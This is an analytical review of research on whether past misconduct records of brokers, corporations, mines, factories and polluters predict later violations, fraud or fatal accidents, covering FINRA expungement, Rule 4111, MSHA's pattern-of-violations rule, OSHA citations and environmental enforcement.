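Many advisers ask to have allegations removed from BrokerCheck (known as expungement). Under FINRA's rules, arbitrators may grant a request only if a customer's allegation was false, clearly mistaken or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved. Honigsberg and Jacob found 6,660 requests filed between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations made by customers and firms. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

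Brokers with an expunged allegation and no other record had a yearly risk of new misconduct 2.3 percentage points higher than brokers with no record, where the base rate was 0.70%. (New misconduct here includes allegations that were later expunged.) If arbitrators had removed only baseless allegations, the two groups should have had about the same risk. Honigsberg and Jacob report the risk for brokers with expunged allegations as 3.3 times that of the average broker, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, because adding 2.3 to 0.70 gives 3.0%, which is about 4.3 times the average.

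An allegation that stayed on the record added 5.2 points, so the arbitrators tended to clear the less risky brokers. The researchers also point out that even a well-run process might rightly clear a broker whose behaviour was questionable but fell short of misconduct, and that such a broker would still be riskier than one with no complaints. They think the gap is too large and lasts too long for this to explain it easily.

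They then asked whether expungement leads to more misconduct. Simply comparing brokers who win expungement with those who lose can't answer this, because the two groups may differ in other ways. But FINRA's computer draws a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and the two sides strike out names and rank the rest. Arbitrators range from those who approve nearly every request to those who approve hardly any, so a broker who draws a lenient list is more likely to win for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A list that was 10 percentage points more lenient raised the chance of success by 9 to 14 points.

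Honigsberg and Jacob used this chance variation to estimate the effect on brokers whose cases could have gone either way. They measured each list's leniency by both the average and the median leniency of its arbitrators.

| Effect of winning expungement | Using the average arbitrator | Using the median arbitrator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Further years with any allegation, expunged or not | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.31 |
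| Further years with a successful expungement | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The result in the second row is well supported because both methods found it statistically significant. But it may show only that brokers who have won one request to erase a record know how to win another. Later tests found that these brokers filed more requests and succeeded more often. The first row is the better test of conduct because it counts an allegation whether or not the broker managed to erase it, but the two methods disagree on that result. It is plausible that erasing a record raises reoffending, but the evidence is weaker than the random lists might lead a reader to expect.

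If the effect is real, it could have several causes. FINRA's guidelines recommend heavier penalties for repeat offenders, so a broker whose record has been wiped risks less by offending again. Winning may also make brokers overconfident. And by one of the two measures, brokers who won were 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm, which gave them more time to offend. None of this shows that a first offence causes a second, because all the brokers had faced an allegation and the lists affected only whether it stayed on the record.

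### Using records to select advisers and firms

Combining many disclosures can predict harm to investors better than checking only whether a broker has a record. Qureshi and Sokobin, economists at FINRA, took this approach in 2015. Honigsberg and Jacob report that the 20% of brokers with the highest predicted risk were associated with more than 55% of the cases of harm to investors. Brokers in that group were therefore about five times as likely as other brokers to be involved in harm.

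In an earlier study, *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers*, Dimmock and Gerken (2012) used investment managers' mandatory SEC disclosures. Past regulatory and legal violations helped predict fraud, as did conflicts of interest and weak monitoring. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases. Cases were more concentrated in the high-risk group than in the forecast for brokers, but the other 95% of firms still accounted for 71% of the frauds.

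FINRA now uses a similar method to identify risky brokerage firms. Under Rule 4111, which took effect in 2022, FINRA annually counts the disclosures about a firm and its brokers, including customer awards and settlements, regulatory actions, criminal matters and dismissals after allegations. It also counts brokers who came from firms that FINRA had expelled. It then compares the totals, adjusted for the number of brokers, with thresholds for firms of similar size.

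FINRA does not automatically penalize a firm that crosses the thresholds. Its staff first review the firm, which has one chance to get back below them by reducing its own staff. If FINRA still considers the firm a high risk, it can require the firm to keep money in an account with restricted withdrawals, or impose other conditions. The review is sensible because many people with bad records do not reoffend in any one year.

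The rule depends on the quality of the records. Expungement removes an allegation from FINRA's internal database as well as from BrokerCheck, so a firm whose brokers have allegations expunged will look safer than it is. FINRA has since tightened its expungement rules, according to *Investors beware*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

Advisers can also leave FINRA's oversight. Honigsberg et al. (2022) identified thousands with records of serious misconduct who had left the federal regulatory system but continued to advise investors, often under state insurance licences. Any later offences may never appear on BrokerCheck, so measured rates of reoffending may be too low.

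It is still unclear whether Rule 4111 has reduced harm to investors. Research by Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson on FINRA's wider efforts to discipline "bad" brokers found that problem advisers often left one firm and reappeared elsewhere (summarised in Basilico, 2025, *Does Regulation Actually Clean Up Bad Behavior?*). If firms respond to Rule 4111 by dismissing brokers with long records, their own figures will improve even if those brokers go on harming clients elsewhere, so a fair test of the rule would have to follow the brokers as well as the firms.

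## Companies' regulatory records as a sign of weak controls

FINRA's rule for high-risk brokerages treats a bad record as information about the firm as well as about its brokers. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to companies in general. If violations stem from the organisation itself, they should continue even when its people change.

### How one weakness can lead to many violations

Miller (2024), in *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, points out that codes of conduct, personnel policies and internal audit usually cover the whole firm. Suppose that a manufacturer halves its internal audit team, and nobody now checks whether its plants file their safety reports on time or whether their stock records match what is in the warehouse. One plant files a late report and gets a small fine, and a wrong stock figure ends up in the annual accounts. The late report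 doesn't cause the accounting error, but an outsider who sees the fine has some reason to suspect the error.

A company's culture could have the same effect even where its formal controls look adequate, if managers learn that hitting a target matters more than how they hit it. Pressure for profit could too, because a manager can improve this quarter's result either by postponing maintenance or by booking sales early. The right remedy would depend on the cause. Hiring more auditors would help the manufacturer above but may do little at a company whose senior managers want the rules bent.

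One might also expect no link, because safety staff and accountants at many companies have different managers and use different software. The earlier research that Miller reviews is mixed. US pharmaceutical companies that failed inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were more likely to restate their accounts, but a study of Taiwanese firms found no association between weak operational controls and restatements.

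### Regulatory penalties and restated accounts

Miller tested the link with Violation Tracker, a database compiled by the research group Good Jobs First. It covers penalties from US federal regulators and the Justice Department since 2000, for offences such as pollution, unpaid wages, price-fixing and unsafe workplaces. For 2000 to 2019, it held about 397,000 penalties against public and private companies. Miller combined it with accounting data on 6,297 firms, which gave 48,946 firm-years. She dropped firm-years with SEC penalties, because a single accounting failure could have led to both the penalty and the restatement.

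Firms received penalties in about 7% of firm-years. The median penalty total in those years was $53,000, which is small for a listed company, but the average was nearly $800,000, so the data include both minor and serious violations.

Miller's main method, coarsened exact matching, compared firm-years with a penalty to similar firm-years without one. Matched firms were in the same narrow industry, had the same type of auditor (large or small), and had either both made a profit or both made a loss. They also fell in the same quarter of the sample on debt, age, profitability and other measures. Her second method, entropy balancing, gave more weight to the comparison firms that most resembled the penalised ones, until the two groups matched on average. The unadjusted differences in the table are calculated from the correlations she reports.

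| Restatement | Share of all firm-years | Unadjusted difference with a penalty | Difference after matching | Difference after entropy balancing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In the same year | 8.7% | 0.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| In any later year of the study | 22.2% | 2.1 points | 7.5 points | 7.2 points |

When penalised companies were matched with similar companies that had not been penalised, a penalty raised the chance of a restatement by about a sixth of the average rate in the same year and by about a third in later years. The unadjusted differences are much smaller because penalised companies tend to be older and more profitable, and such companies restate less often. An investor therefore learns almost nothing from a penalty about a company's chance of restating that year unless they compare the company with similar ones.

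The later-year result is larger but harder to interpret. A firm that stays listed for fifteen years has more chances to restate than one listed for three, and older, profitable firms may well stay listed longer. One restatement can also count as a "later" restatement for several of a firm's earlier years, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Penalty size had no clear relation to restatements in the same year, but larger penalties were associated with more restatements later. When Miller tested workplace-safety and environmental penalties separately, each predicted later restatements.

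Many restatements correct honest mistakes, so the study does not show that penalties predict fraud. Its result still fits the weak-controls explanation quite well, because poor checking should lead to both mistakes and fraud.

Violation Tracker dates the penalty, not the conduct, so the order of events is also less clear than it looks. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, estimates from prosecutions and accounting cases that punishment usually comes two to four years after the misconduct ends. Restatements also come some time after the accounts they correct, so a penalty in 2012 and a restatement in 2014 might both concern events in 2010. The penalty would still have been a useful warning to an investor in 2012, but it would not be evidence that one violation led to the other.

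### A five-year record of violations

In *Profiling*, Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) looked for persistent violators rather than single penalties. They gathered US federal enforcement actions from 1994 to 2011 on product safety, antitrust and labour law, and added companies' reported emissions of toxic chemicals. In each of these four areas, they ranked companies from one to ten against others in the same industry, and gave zero to those with nothing on record. They then added the four ranks and averaged the total over five years.

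The index counts violations without weighting them by seriousness, and some of the emissions may have been legal, so it can't show whether minor violations alone predict misreporting. Its advantage is that it averages five years, so one unlucky inspection has little effect.

The researchers used the index to predict misreporting in the following year. They estimated how the risk would change if a company's record worsened from the average by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies vary), with all other variables held at their averages.

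| Misreporting in the following year | Average record | Worse record |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts that the company later restated | 12% | 13.1% |
| Restatements likely to be more severe | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| SEC enforcement release (AAER) | 0.44% | 0.55% |
| Shareholder class action over accounts or disclosure | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The relative increase was largest for SEC enforcement, at 25%. In absolute terms, that is 0.11 percentage points, or about one more case for every 900 firm-years. The link was strongest for the companies with the worst records, which had violations in 81% of years, and weakest for sporadic offenders, which had them in 10% of years.

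Kedia and colleagues also controlled for the F-score, a standard measure of fraud risk calculated from a company's accounts. The violation record still predicted misreporting, so it contains some information that the accounts do not. To measure how much the record would improve an auditor's forecasts, one would rank companies by the F-score alone and then with the record added, and count how many later frauds appeared near the top of each list. The researchers instead ran regressions on past cases, and the small absolute increases they found suggest that the improvement would be modest.

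Their best evidence for the organisational explanation comes from 298 chief executives who had each worked at more than one firm. Comparing the same person's firms with each other removed the effect of any fixed trait of the executive, and the company's violation record still predicted misreporting in six of eight tests. Character is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the result doesn't rule it out, because the identity of the chief executive also mattered in six of the eight tests.

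Another of their tests gives less support to the idea that weak controls are the cause. About 7% of the sample had reported a material weakness in internal controls. If such weaknesses explained the link, controlling for them should have reduced it, but it made little difference. The reported weaknesses also did not predict class actions, the outcome in this test. Companies may fail to notice or admit their weaknesses, which would make reported weaknesses a poor measure of weak controls. But it's also possible that culture or pressure for profit matters more than the quality of the formal controls.

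### Wage theft and pressure for profit

Raghunandan's 2021 study of wage theft, which Miller summarises, supports the profit-pressure explanation. Wage theft means paying workers less than the law requires, for example by not paying overtime, and it directly raises profits. Raghunandan found that wage theft penalties were more likely, and larger, when companies had an incentive to manage their earnings. Weak controls alone would not explain this, since poor record-keeping should lead to underpayment whether or not a company is close to a profit target.

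He also found that companies caught at wage theft were more likely to shift to outright financial misconduct afterwards. The penalty may have closed off one way of raising profits, so managers turned to another. A related study found that companies fined for safety violations in one US state later had fewer violations there but more in other states. If companies do respond this way, stable differences between them only partly explain why one violation predicts another, because the punishment also changes what they do next. But the companies caught at wage theft may instead have been under growing financial pressure, which led first to wage theft and then to fraud.

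### Do large companies simply do more?

A well-supported objection is that a company's size, rather than weak controls, may explain both its minor and its serious violations. The most common finding in the 33 studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed was that larger companies are more likely to offend.

Ranking companies by their number of violations can give the opposite result from ranking them by their rate of violations. If one company has 20 violations at 100 plants and another has 3 at 5 plants, the first has more violations, but the second has three times as many per plant. Kluin and colleagues describe a real example, in which firms with more facilities had more environmental violations in total but a lower rate.

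Miller's study is vulnerable to this objection because her control variables include profitability, debt and age, but not sales, assets or the number of employees. Her control for large auditors is only a rough substitute for these measures of size. A group with 200 subsidiaries has more sites that a regulator can fine and more sets of accounts to combine, so it could have more penalties and more restatements without being careless.

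Kedia and colleagues answer the objection better. They controlled for each company's market value and age, and in a further test paired violators with similar non-violators in the same industry and year. In the paired sample, a bad record still predicted restatements and SEC enforcement, but not class actions or the more severe restatements. The paired sample was much smaller, so this test could have missed a real effect.

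Market value is also an imperfect measure of how many chances a company has to break rules. A discount chain with 2,000 shops and a luxury retailer with 50 might be worth the same, but the discount chain would face many more inspections. Size probably explains a good part of the raw link between small and large violations, and complexity may explain some of the rest. A regulator looking for weak controls should therefore use violations per site or per inspection where possible.

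### Repeat offending after punishment

If lasting weaknesses in companies' controls cause violations, companies should keep offending until somebody fixes those weaknesses. Kluin and colleagues found that a small share of companies commits a large share of recorded offences. One of the studies they reviewed followed 3,385 large US companies from 1996 to 2013 and counted alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive conduct and environmental offences. Nearly 85% of the companies had no or almost no cases, while 2.9% had many. Even the frequent offenders had fewer cases over time, so a bad record doesn't mean a company will keep offending at the same rate.

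The review also shows why researchers need to follow the same companies over time. In one study of workplace safety, companies with earlier violations had more later violations than other companies, but they tended to have fewer than they'd had in earlier years. This pattern fits stable differences between companies better than it fits a process in which each violation makes the next more likely. It could also arise because regulators step in after an unusually bad year, or because the year after a bad one tends to be closer to normal.

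Kluin and colleagues describe the evidence on whether punishment reduces reoffending as mixed. An early example is Simpson and Koper's 1992 study of 38 corporations that had faced serious antitrust charges between 1928 and 1981. Simpson and Koper found some signs that companies reoffended less after a guilty verdict, and after US law made antitrust offences felonies instead of misdemeanours. But these results were not robust, and the characteristics of the industry had a much stronger effect.

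Prosecutors now sometimes try to repair a company's controls directly. They can settle a criminal case through a guilty plea, which is a conviction, or through a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, which lets the company avoid conviction if it meets certain conditions. These often include improving its compliance programme. If weak controls cause violations, such agreements should reduce violations.

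Shirley studied 212 settlements with listed US companies between 2001 and 2018, 127 of them agreements without a conviction and 85 guilty pleas. She compared each company's yearly risk of misconduct before and after its first settlement.

| Change in yearly risk after the settlement | Agreement without conviction | Guilty plea | p-value for the difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crime that the Justice Department prosecuted | −14 points | +2 points | 0.04 |
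| Accounting misconduct in an SEC release | −8 points | 0 points | 0.12 |
| Regulatory violation | +7 points | 0 points | 0.12 |

Some of the large fall in prosecuted crime was inevitable because every company in the sample had committed a prosecuted crime before its first settlement. Prosecutors also use the two kinds of settlement for different offences. They settled 84% of financial crimes through agreements without conviction, but obtained guilty pleas in 30 of 34 environmental cases. Comparing the two kinds of settlement therefore partly means comparing bribery or fraud with pollution.

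Shirley's figures give little support to her conclusion that companies with agreements were more likely to have later regulatory violations than those that pleaded guilty. The difference was not statistically significant, and among companies prosecuted for financial crimes, the increase was larger after guilty pleas (15 points) than after agreements (9 points).

The conditions of the agreements test the organisational explanation more directly. Shirley found no clear further reduction in crime when prosecutors required a new or improved compliance programme, a compliance overseer or an independent monitor. She also cites a 2023 study by Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, in which companies had fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was in place and more after the monitor left. The monitors seem to have changed behaviour temporarily without fixing whatever had caused the violations. These findings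 don't refute the organisational explanation, because a company may adopt a compliance programme on paper without changing its culture or profit targets.

In *Financial statement fraud, recidivism and punishment*, Wang, Ashton and Jaafar (2023) studied repeated accounting fraud by listed Chinese companies, using 1,010 firm-years of fraud from 2007 to 2019. Repeat fraud was less likely after fines and warnings from the national securities regulator, and after orders from its regional offices to correct the problem. It was more likely after the mildest punishment, usually public criticism by a stock exchange.

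Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that mild punishment fails to deter. However, the stock exchanges handle the least severe cases, so the companies they criticised differed from the others before anyone punished them. A simple deterrence explanation is also less convincing because the maximum legal fine was only 600,000 yuan (about $87,000) for most of the period. Damage to the company's reputation or closer supervision may have mattered more. Still, the result suggests that a mild punishment doesn't guarantee that a company will behave well afterwards.

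### The Justice Department and prior misconduct

In October 2021, US Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in a speech that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had already reached a resolution with the Justice Department. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb quotes the figure in its memorandum *DOJ Announces First Set of Revisions Strengthening Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*. Shirley's counts are consistent with it, since about 28 of her 212 settlements (13%) were with a company that had already settled during the same period.

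Monaco announced that prosecutors would consider a company's whole criminal, civil and regulatory record, not only similar misconduct, when deciding how to resolve a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOJ Announces Policy Changes to “Invigorate” Efforts to Combat Corporate Crime* (2021). The record also included violations by parents, subsidiaries and other companies in the same group. The policy was therefore based on the assumption that violations in one area are informative about a company's conduct in others.

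The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which represents business interests, objected that data did not appear to support the new policies. The objection is fair for the 10% to 20% figure, which covers only offenders and includes no comparison with other companies. Kedia and colleagues provide some of the missing support, since they found that violations in other areas were linked to later misreporting after controlling for company size.

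The results do not support counting every violation across a corporate group without adjusting for the group's size. Without that adjustment, almost any very large company would have a bad record, as nearly all of Sutherland's 70 corporations did. The Justice Department sets such policies by memorandum, and later officials can replace them, so prosecutors may not follow the 2021 approach in 2026.

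## Environmental and workplace-safety records as predictors of serious harm

Companies' regulatory records give a modest warning of misstated accounts, but regulators issue most citations for other reasons. An inspector cites a factory for an unguarded machine, for example, because it could injure or even kill a worker. It therefore matters more whether minor safety and environmental violations predict deaths, explosions and serious pollution.

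Physical safety is also a good subject for testing whether minor violations predict serious harm. Inspectors write many minor citations, which researchers can compare with a small number of grave events. A company can rarely hide a death at work, whereas the SEC may never discover an accounting fraud, so records of deaths depend less on how closely a regulator was watching.

US mining has unusually full records. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects underground mines at least once a quarter and surface mines at least twice a year (Kelley and Roghanchi, 2026, *Temporal machine learning for predicting accidents and violations in the mining industry*). MSHA counted about 174,000 citations and orders in 2009.

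### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In the 1930s he analysed about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

The triangle implies both that the ratio of small to large accidents is steady and that they have the same causes, so that preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones. The first claim could be true without the second. Suppose a restaurant chain has 30 cut fingers for every kitchen fire, year after year. Giving the cooks protective gloves would reduce the cuts but not the fires.

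*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews the objections to the triangle. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original data are no longer available, and he did not define his categories clearly enough for others to repeat the work. Manuele argued that fatal accidents often happen without any warning from smaller ones. Some studies have found that minor and severe accidents have the same causes, while others have found different causes.

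The immediate causes of minor injuries and deaths differ in US mines. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the most common causes of each kind of incident from 2000 to 2012. Handling materials and using hand tools caused 56% of the injuries that needed medical treatment but no time off or restricted work. Neither was among the ten most common causes of death. Haulage equipment and other machinery caused almost half of the deaths.

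### Deaths at 27,446 mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether smaller incidents at a mine predicted a death there in the following year. They used MSHA's records for 27,446 mines that had operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. Almost half were sand and gravel mines, and a fifth were coal mines. For each mine and year, they counted four kinds of incident and recorded whether anyone died there the year after. They treated one death the same as many, so that a single disaster could not dominate the results.

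There were 668 mine-years with a death. Judging by how long the mines stayed active, the data cover roughly 215,000 mine-years, so the base rate was about 0.3%. (The paper says that 86.3% of cases had no death, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

These data can't confirm Heinrich's ratio because mines must report all injuries that need more than first aid but only certain kinds of near miss, such as roof falls, fires and explosions. The records therefore contain far more injuries than near misses, the reverse of Heinrich's triangle. Yorio and Moore asked instead whether an additional incident raised the risk of a later death by more if the incident was more severe.

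The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. For an event as rare as a death at a mine, the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk.

| Incident in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio for a death, per additional incident | Same, with hours worked and other incidents held constant |
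|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every kind of incident predicted deaths on its own, but mine size explains much of this. In the year before a death, mines averaged 5.5 injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, compared with 0.5 in other cases, but the rate per hour worked was only about twice as high. When the researchers held hours worked and other incidents constant, the two most common kinds of injury barely improved the forecast.

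Sixty-nine of the mines had deaths in two or more years. If every mine had faced the same yearly risk, chance would have produced only about ten such mines. Differences in mine size could explain many of the rest.

Moore and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as lower and upper bounds, because controlling for hours may remove part of a real effect. The adjusted figures are more useful to an inspector who already knows a mine's size.

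Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the number of working days lost or restricted because of injuries in the previous year. With hours worked held constant, mines with 1 to 16 such days were no more likely to have a death than mines with none. The odds ratio was 1.75 for mines with 17 to 100 days and 2.69 for those with more than 100. (Without the control for hours, the odds ratio for the last group was 17.34.) This is the best evidence in the study that a bad injury record predicts deaths. But the researchers chose the cut-off points after trying several, so the pattern may be weaker in new data.

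The average number of lost days per incident helps to distinguish severe injuries from slight ones, because a total of a hundred lost days could come from one shattered leg or thirty sprained wrists. Mines that averaged more than ten lost or restricted days per incident had higher odds of a later death (odds ratio 1.64, controlling for hours), while an average of one to three days made no clear difference. Severe injuries therefore seem to be a better warning of a later death than a large number of slight ones.

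Surprisingly, near misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment, even though they harmed no one. This may be because of the kinds of incidents mines have to report. Moore and colleagues found that 73% of the near misses were roof falls and another 14% involved hoisting equipment. A roof fall in an empty passage may differ from a fatal one only in that no one was underneath.

The type of mine, which the model did not control for, may also explain some of the association. Open gravel pits have no roof to fall, so a high count of near misses may partly indicate that a mine is underground, and underground mines could have more deaths for other reasons. A comparison among underground coal mines alone would show whether roof falls still predicted deaths. Even if they did, the effect of each one would be small. At an odds ratio of 1.02, ten additional near misses would raise the odds of a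 death by about 22%.

Shared immediate causes do not easily explain why disabling injuries predict deaths, because handling materials caused 46% of these injuries but few deaths. The injuries may predict deaths because both reflect something broader about the mine, such as poor supervision or pressure to produce.

### Mine-safety citations and the "pattern of violations" rule

Violations and injuries are separate outcomes, since a mine can break many rules without hurting anyone. The Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion of methane and coal dust killed 29 miners in April 2010, is the case most often used to show that citations matter. *MSHA's Pattern of Violations Authority* (Welzien, 2011) reports that inspectors had issued the mine more than 500 citations in 2009, with penalties of almost $900,000. The average US mine received roughly ten citations that year, although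 that average includes thousands of small surface operations.

We can't tell from a single disaster how many mines had similar records and no explosion, even if this record looks like an obvious warning in hindsight. Even the more serious citations greatly outnumber deaths. MSHA calls a violation "significant and substantial" if it is reasonably likely to result in a serious injury or illness. About 28% of the citations and orders in 2009, almost 49,000, were in this category, while only about fifty mines a year had a death between 2000 and 2012.

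US law directs MSHA to look for repeated violations of this kind, and under the 1977 Mine Act, a mine with a "pattern of violations" faces much harsher treatment. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021), the agency reviews every mine's violations and injuries at least once a year. Under eCFR's *Pattern criteria*, the official online text of the rule, inspectors' orders against mines that failed to correct significant and substantial violations also count toward a pattern.

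Each further significant and substantial citation then leads to an order to withdraw miners, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, which calls the rule MSHA's "nuclear option". This continues until MSHA has inspected the whole mine and found no such violation. MSHA says Congress wanted mine operators to find and fix the root causes of these violations instead of correcting them one at a time.

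For decades the rule had little effect. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) found that MSHA had never successfully exercised its pattern-of-violations authority in 32 years. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, MSHA also reported an error in the computer program it used to screen mines. MSHA (2013) introduced a new rule, effective March 2013, to simplify the criteria and make their use more consistent.

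The rule's design fits the evidence on injuries fairly well. It focuses on violations that could seriously hurt someone, so a hundred trivial citations should not put a mine on the list. It also uses the mine's accident record and applies to individual mines instead of whole companies. This does not show that the rule saves lives, which would require comparing mines just above the threshold with similar mines just below it.

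Kelley and Roghanchi trained neural networks on each mine's quarterly accidents, injuries and violations from 2010 to 2024. Each network predicted whether one kind of accident or violation would occur at a mine in the next quarter. The researchers tested the ten most common kinds of each in six groups of mines, for a total of 60 tests for accidents and 60 for violations.

They judged the forecasts by recall and precision. Recall is the share of actual events that the model predicted. Precision, or predictive value, is the share of the model's warnings that came true.

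| Result | Accident tests | Violation tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall and precision both above 50% | 2 | 12 |
| Only recall above 50% | 8 | 20 |
| Only precision above 50% | 6 | 4 |
| Both below 50% | 44 | 24 |

The models did better than random guessing, but they predicted violations much better than accidents. This is partly because common events are easier to forecast, and the full database contains about 3.0 million violations and 267,000 accidents. Violations also follow a regular pattern, because inspectors return every few months and often find the same sort of problem.

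Citations may still be useful for preventing deaths. The models had to predict the exact kind of accident in a three-month period, which is harder than ranking mines by their overall danger, and most of the accidents were not fatal. The study also combined earlier accidents and violations, so it does not show how much the violations contributed. But a mine's record was clearly more useful for predicting its next citation than its next accident, and a regulator could easily assume that a model that predicts citations well also predicts accidents well.

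### Correcting only the cited problem

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most US workplaces outside mining, but inspects them much less often than mines are inspected. When an OSHA inspector finds a violation, the company must correct it. In *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022) asked whether companies also fix related problems. They studied 2,965 listed US manufacturers and the 4,474 violations that OSHA recorded against them from 2000 to 2014.

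Each additional past violation was associated with a 7% lower rate of repeat violations, in which a company breaks the same clause again, and a 3% higher rate of violations of other clauses. Because repeat violations made up only 3% of the total, the overall rate was still about 2% higher.

A lasting difference between careful and careless companies could easily explain the increase but not the decrease, because careless companies should have broken the same clause more often too. Fan and colleagues conclude that companies correct the specific breach without making wider improvements. For example, a factory that OSHA cites for having no written procedure for storing chemicals might write one but never train its staff to follow it. The next inspector would then cite the factory under a different clause.

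The legal definition of a repeat violation makes this conclusion less certain. OSHA issues a repeat citation only within three years of the final order on the earlier one, so if a company violates the same clause again after five years, the study counts this as a violation of a different clause. The count of past violations covers all recorded violations, so some companies with long records may have had old ones that could no longer lead to a repeat citation.

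A separate test that counted only violations from the previous year partly addresses this objection. For each recent violation, the rate of repeat violations was still lower by 0.0046 per 10,000 employees (about 14% of the average), while the rate of other violations was higher by 0.46 (about 42%). A recent citation is therefore a much stronger sign of further violations than an old one.

If companies fix only the specific violations they are cited for, a regulator should not treat a lack of repeat citations as proof that a company has reformed. A factory could fix every cited fault and still have a supervisor who ignores safety whenever an order is late. The regulator would learn more by checking whether citations of all kinds have fallen.

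Higher average fines and certification under OHSAS 18001 seemed to weaken the link between past and later violations. OHSAS 18001 is a voluntary standard that requires companies to keep checking and improving their safety management. The estimates imply that certified companies with more past violations had slightly fewer later ones. But companies choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already have had managers who took safety seriously. The study also counted violations rather than injuries, so it can't show whether narrow correction leads to more serious harm.

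### Repeat polluters in England

Environmental regulators also deal with companies that keep offending after punishment. *Pinpointing Persistent Polluters* (2023) examined the Environment Agency's actions against companies in England between 2000 and 2016, using data obtained through a freedom of information request. Of the 2,952 companies in the final sample, 528 (18%) had more than one offence. These repeat offenders accounted for half of the 4,866 recorded offences, and one company had 182.

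The study compared repeat offenders with companies that had offended once, using what was known about each company at its first recorded offence.

| Feature of the company | Odds ratio for repeat offending |
|---|---:|
| Large, compared with small or medium-sized | 2.99 |
| Utility, compared with professional and administrative firms | 2.59 |
| Less than about three years old | 1.71 |
| Trade or transport, compared with professional and administrative firms | 0.59 |
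| Fined for the first offence | No significant difference |

The article describes large companies as almost three times as likely to reoffend as smaller ones. This overstates the difference, because the figure is an odds ratio and reoffending was too common for it to approximate the relative risk. If 15% of the smaller companies reoffended, an odds ratio of 2.99 would mean that about 35% of the large ones did, a little over twice the rate.

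Large companies and utilities probably had more sites where something could go wrong, and the study could not adjust for this because it had no count of sites. The number of sites is less likely to explain the result for new companies, which would usually have fewer. New companies may lack experience with the rules or be cutting costs to survive.

A fine made no clear difference to whether a company offended again. Most of the companies that were not fined received a caution instead, and the Environment Agency presumably chose fines for the worse cases. If the fined companies were already more likely to reoffend, fines could have deterred some of them without the comparison showing it. Companies also had unequal time to reoffend during the study, from fifteen years for those that first offended in 2001 to a few months at most for those that first offended in 2016.

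The study provides little evidence on whether minor pollution predicts major pollution. Every company in the sample had already offended, and the agency's data did not describe each incident. A small spill and months of illegal dumping could each count as one offence.

### Violation history and penalties under US environmental law

*Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007) used more detailed records. The US Clean Water Act requires facilities that discharge pollutants into rivers and lakes to hold a permit, measure their discharges and report the results. A federal database shows whether a facility exceeded its limits, by how much, and whether its report was late. Unlike most regulatory records, these figures don't require an inspector's visit, but their accuracy depends on facilities reporting honestly.

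Companies with the worst environmental records faced more inspections and sanctions, but these measures had little effect on whether they offended again. More profitable companies had better records overall. Interviews with inspectors showed that official records captured only part of the inspectors' work, so some companies with no recorded sanction may have received informal warnings. If so, sanctions would look less effective than they were.

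Comparing companies before and after a penalty may also miss the main way penalties work. A plant may install cleaner equipment because it expects much harsher treatment after its next violation. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer studied this possibility in US enforcement of air-pollution law in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). The Environmental Protection Agency designates some repeat offenders as "high priority violators" and fines them more heavily.

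The three economists modeled how plants decide when to invest in reducing pollution, given the penalties they expect. They estimated that replacing this escalating system with constant fines would raise the damage from pollution by 164%. This simulated figure depends on the model's assumptions about how far ahead plants plan. Still, it suggests how violation records could be useful even though past sanctions have weak effects. A record that predicts little by itself can help a regulator because companies behave better when they know that the next violation will bring a larger penalty.

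### Injury rates and process safety

Counting injuries can mislead a company about its risk of disaster. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and cut hands, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control. Making workers wear gloves and hold the handrail can reduce injuries without making a tank any less likely to overflow. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker examined the company's five US refineries. The panel found in its 2007 report that BP had mistaken improving personal-injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety.

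The mining results suggest a similar division among minor incidents. After the researchers accounted for hours worked, disabling injuries, long absences and roof falls that hit nobody predicted deaths, but injuries that led to few or no days off work did not. A regulator trying to predict fatal accidents should therefore give most weight to incidents in which a serious hazard got out of control, even if it did little harm.

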